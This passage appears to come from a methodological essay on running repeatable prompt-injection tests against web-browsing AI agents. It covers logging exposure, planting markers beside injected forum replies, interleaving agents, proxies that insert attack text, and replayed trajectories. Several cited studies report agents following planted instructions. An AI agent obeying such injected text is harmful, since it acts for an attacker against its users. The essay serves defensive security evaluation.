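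Repeatability also depends on how the page is saved. A common method stores the server's responses and replays them later, but a modern page keeps exchanging data with its server, and a replay cannot reproduce that. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) proposes recording the page's activity inside the browser instead. These recordings differed from the baseline by an average of 0.7% in the calls that scripts make to browser functions, compared with 13% for ordinary archives. The figures come from web measurement, and the text of a forum reply is probably easier to preserve than script activity, but a replay could well miss an injection in an advertisement that loads late.

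After the run, the researcher checks the thread again from the logged-out browser. Together, the records settle most cases.

| What the records contain | How to count the run |
|---|---|
| Injection in the model's input | Exposure, even if a moderator deleted the reply afterwards |
| Injection in the saved page but not in the model's input | Served but not read |
| A gate, and no thread | Blocked |
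| Thread without the reply, which was visible before and after | Different version served |
| Thread without the reply, which was visible before but not after | Unclear: deletion or a different version |
| No thread and no gate | Agent went elsewhere |

Worst-case bounds can account for the unclear runs. If a filter hid a reply for ten minutes before a moderator restored it, the page would look like a different version during that time, and only more frequent checks would detect the change.

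Someone testing a commercial agent often has only the two visibility checks and the agent's answer. These can show that the reply was visible, but not that the agent read it.

Tests in simulated settings show how much the extra records can change a result. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted injections in simulated apps such as email and payments, and logged whether the text reached the agent. In most scenarios, they had told the agent to read the user's texts or emails, so that the planted records would lie on its path. On average across 16 models, the injection still reached the agent in only 56.0% of runs. Agents followed it in 10.2% of all runs and in 19.5% of the runs where it arrived. (These runs also contained three other hazards, such as an error message that left the outcome of an action unclear.)

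More capable models also came across the planted text more often, so a raw rate would flatter the weaker ones.

Saved records also let someone else regrade the runs. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two judging methods to the same 14,560 runs of a piece of agent software. The two methods gave similar rates for completed attacks, 5.6% and 5.3%, but different rates for partial compliance, 2.0% and 7.3%. Under the first method, hostile content reached the model in another 21.6% of runs that counted as neither completed attacks nor partial compliance. The assessment recommends reviewing these runs, which requires saved records.

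### A marker beside the injection

A marker is a harmless, unusual piece of text in the same position as the injection. For instance, the vacuum cleaner reply might end with a meaningless code, which the researcher would search for in the model's input after each run. Earlier tests of AI search services used unguessable codes in a similar way.

If the researcher can see the model's input, searching it for the injection itself works nearly as well as using a marker. The marker helps more with closed products, where the researcher sees only what the agent writes. The user's request could ask for the names of everyone who replied in the thread, so that the name of the account that posted the injection serves as the marker. If that name appears in the answer, the agent read at least as far as that account's reply.

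A missing marker is weaker evidence, because the agent may have read the reply and left the name out. The request also makes the agent read more of the thread than it normally would, which makes it more likely to encounter the injection. And the software may cut a long reply short, so that the agent receives the first line, with the name, but not the injection further down.

Exact matching can miss nearly every requested injection. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained agents on a simulated web against attacking models that requested injections with a marker. Depending on the version, the attacker requested an injection in 66.5–81.0% of episodes, but the exact marker was visible on the page in fewer than 0.5%. Counting only those episodes as attacks would have discarded nearly all the data, so the researchers used the marker only to diagnose delivery. On a live site, forum software could also prevent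 a match by shortening the marker or turning it into a link. In a screenshot, the researcher has to recognise the characters before matching them. It makes sense to try the marker on a page the agent is certain to read before relying on it elsewhere.

Some runs could include the marker without an injection, to measure how often the agent reaches that spot when it contains nothing suspicious. However, moderators have less reason to delete a harmless reply, so these runs may overestimate how often an agent would be exposed to the real attack.

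### Interleaving the agents

If a company tests agent A in the first half of the week and agent B in the second, a midweek change to the site can look like a difference between the agents. Suppose each agent visits a forum 100 times and obeys a quarter of the injections it reads. A reads the injection on 80 visits. The forum then tightens its rules, and B reads it on only 40. The attack succeeds 20 times against A and 10 times against B.

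Interleaving means running the agents in rounds, with each agent running once per round on the same page. Half of each agent's visits then fall before the change and half after it, so both agents are expected to succeed 15 times. Interleaving also works for comparing one agent with and without a defence. It doesn't lengthen the test. With five-minute runs and the two-minute gaps that Pham-Dinh and colleagues left between visits to a site, four agents finish a round in 26 minutes.

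The agents should run in random order within each round, because one run can affect the next. An agent that sends many requests in a short time may trigger a CAPTCHA for the next agent, and one that obeys the injection may post something in the thread. Random order spreads these effects evenly across the agents but does not remove them. Giving each agent its own network address would separate their traffic, but the addresses would then need to rotate among the agents, or a difference between addresses will look like a difference between agents.

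Injection tests could also borrow two precautions from web measurement. Jueckstock and colleagues visited sites from several networks at once, and restarted the browser for every page visit so that cookies and stored files could not carry over. They also repeated each crawl five times to reduce the effect of temporary errors.

Matched rounds also allow a more sensitive comparison. For their live-web results, Pham-Dinh and colleagues used McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where one agent succeeded and the other failed. Suppose an injection attack hijacks only agent A in 22 rounds and only agent B in 8. If the two agents were equally likely to be hijacked, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. This calculation assumes the rounds are independent, which is doubtful if they all use one thread on one afternoon.

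Interleaving protects only the comparison within a test. It cannot make this year's rate comparable with last year's.

### What a report should state

Researchers have a poor record of writing down even basic details. *A Long Way to the Top* (2018) examined 69 papers that used lists of popular websites. Only nine gave the day of their measurements, seven gave the day they downloaded the list, and two gave both. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) cites a survey of 117 web measurement papers in which 73% did not say which pages they had analysed. These papers did not test injections, but a live-web injection test depends on the same details and several more:

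- the date and time of each post, check and run, with the time zone
- the country and type of network, such as a home connection or a data centre
- the browser's version, window size and declared identity, and whether it reveals that software is controlling it
- whether the agent was signed in, how old the account was, and what earlier runs had done with it
- the version of the agent and its harness, or at least the date of use if the maker doesn't publish versions
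- the full wording and position of the injection, and what counted as success
- the number of runs that passed each of the five steps, for each site and each agent
- the exclusion and retry rules, with the number of runs that each one affected.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues describe their browser setup in almost enough detail to reproduce it. They specify Chromium with a 1280 × 800 window, set to identify as desktop Chrome and hide the usual sign of automation.

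The counts by step matter most, because nobody can take apart an overall rate for twelve sites afterwards.

### How recent benchmarks handle change

Builders of live-web capability tests have begun to plan for page changes. For CAP, Xu and colleagues write and evaluate each task within about a week, and they advise others to publish the evaluation date with their scores. They release each public task with the time they prepared it and, where they can, an archived copy of the page. They also avoid fragile targets, for example by asking for a price range instead of an exact price.

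A week is a short time for a product comparison, but a moderator may delete a planted reply within days. An injection test would therefore need checks before and after each run, even if the researchers finished the whole test quickly. Xu and colleagues also mention that a page may change between the agent's visit and the judge's inspection, which is another reason to judge from a saved copy.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes a maintenance policy for KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents research a subject and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The researchers promise to regularly check by hand 23 web addresses and 20 tasks that rely on data from websites. If a site changes substantially, they will repair or replace the task, publish a new version of the benchmark and archive the old one so that readers can still look up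 the version an old score refers to.

So far this is a promise, and it may be harder to keep for injections. Gill and colleagues try to write tasks that an agent can complete from any of several websites, but an injection sits on one page. If that page disappears, a replacement thread will have different moderators, different surrounding text and perhaps different bot blocking, so the new version may not measure the same thing.

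Han suggests storing each reference answer with a timestamped screenshot of the evidence for it. The equivalent in an injection test is a dated screenshot of the planted reply as a logged-out visitor saw it. Hidden text would not appear in the screenshot, so the researcher should keep the page's code as well.

### Giving up some realism for control

Even with all these measures, a live forum can delete the reply on the first day. Researchers who need many runs can instead hold some of the steps constant, but then they no longer measure those steps.

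One option is to use the live site but add the injection on the way to the agent, as Zhang and colleagues did with search results. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this with whole web pages. It sits between the agent and the internet and inserts one of 820 attack texts into pages from chosen sites. Because the sites themselves are unchanged, moderators can't remove the text, and two agents can visit the same live page at the same moment, one with the injection and one without. Sites can still block bots or change over time, and the tool may change how the connection looks to a site's detection software. It can also insert text where no ordinary user could, such as in the page's header. The paper reports no attack results.

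Hosting the test pages on the researchers' own domain also avoids moderation and provides server logs of every visit. Several of the injection tests described earlier did this, although an agent may trust an unknown domain less than an established forum. The researchers also have to keep the site running unchanged so that others can repeat the test.

Saved pages make a test even more repeatable, because every agent can receive identical content years later. BrowseSafe++ starts from injections observed on pages, keeps their wording, and rewrites the surrounding content to protect privacy. Saved pages don't change between tests, but they also lose most of what a live site does in response to a visitor. For instance, a saved forum may have no working search box, in which case the test can't show whether the agent would have found the thread containing the injection.

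Replayed trajectories fix the agent's route as well. A trajectory is the record of an agent's steps and of what it saw after each one. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan collected 85 trajectories from coding agents and personal assistants. It restarted each one on Reflection's Beam model at the point where an outsider could have placed text, inserted an injection, and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. Every model tested this way reads the injection, so the result is close to a per-exposure rate. But Reflection warns that a model may behave unexpectedly when it continues another model's work. On its own, it might never have opened that page, or might have become suspicious earlier. Reflection also advises caution in comparing models, because Gray Swan had trained its attacking software against Claude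 models. These tests did not cover browser agents on live websites, but the method would transfer easily to recorded browsing sessions.

### Why public archives are a poor substitute

A team repeating an old test may find the original page in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps dated copies of public web pages, but this is becoming less likely as sites block the archive's crawler. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive* (Lozo, 2026) cites a count by Wired that 241 sites were blocking it in April 2026, including 23 news organisations. The publishers fear that AI companies will use archived articles as training data. The archive's director was reportedly in talks to regain access.

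The loss of Reddit, which in 2025 barred the archive from collecting its pages, is more serious for injection tests. Researchers have used Reddit more than any other public platform for planted injections, and its threads change constantly.

Archived pages also work badly as a test environment. Gill and colleagues decided against using them for KNOWS because the archive limits how quickly agents can request pages and its copies of less popular sites are often broken. An archived copy also records what the archive's crawler received on one visit, which may differ from what the agent received.

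Researchers therefore need to keep their own copies. With an outside archive, though, nobody has to trust the researchers not to have edited the page. Researchers could reduce the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of each saved file on the day of the run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. The published hash would show that the copy had not changed since that day, but not that the website served it.
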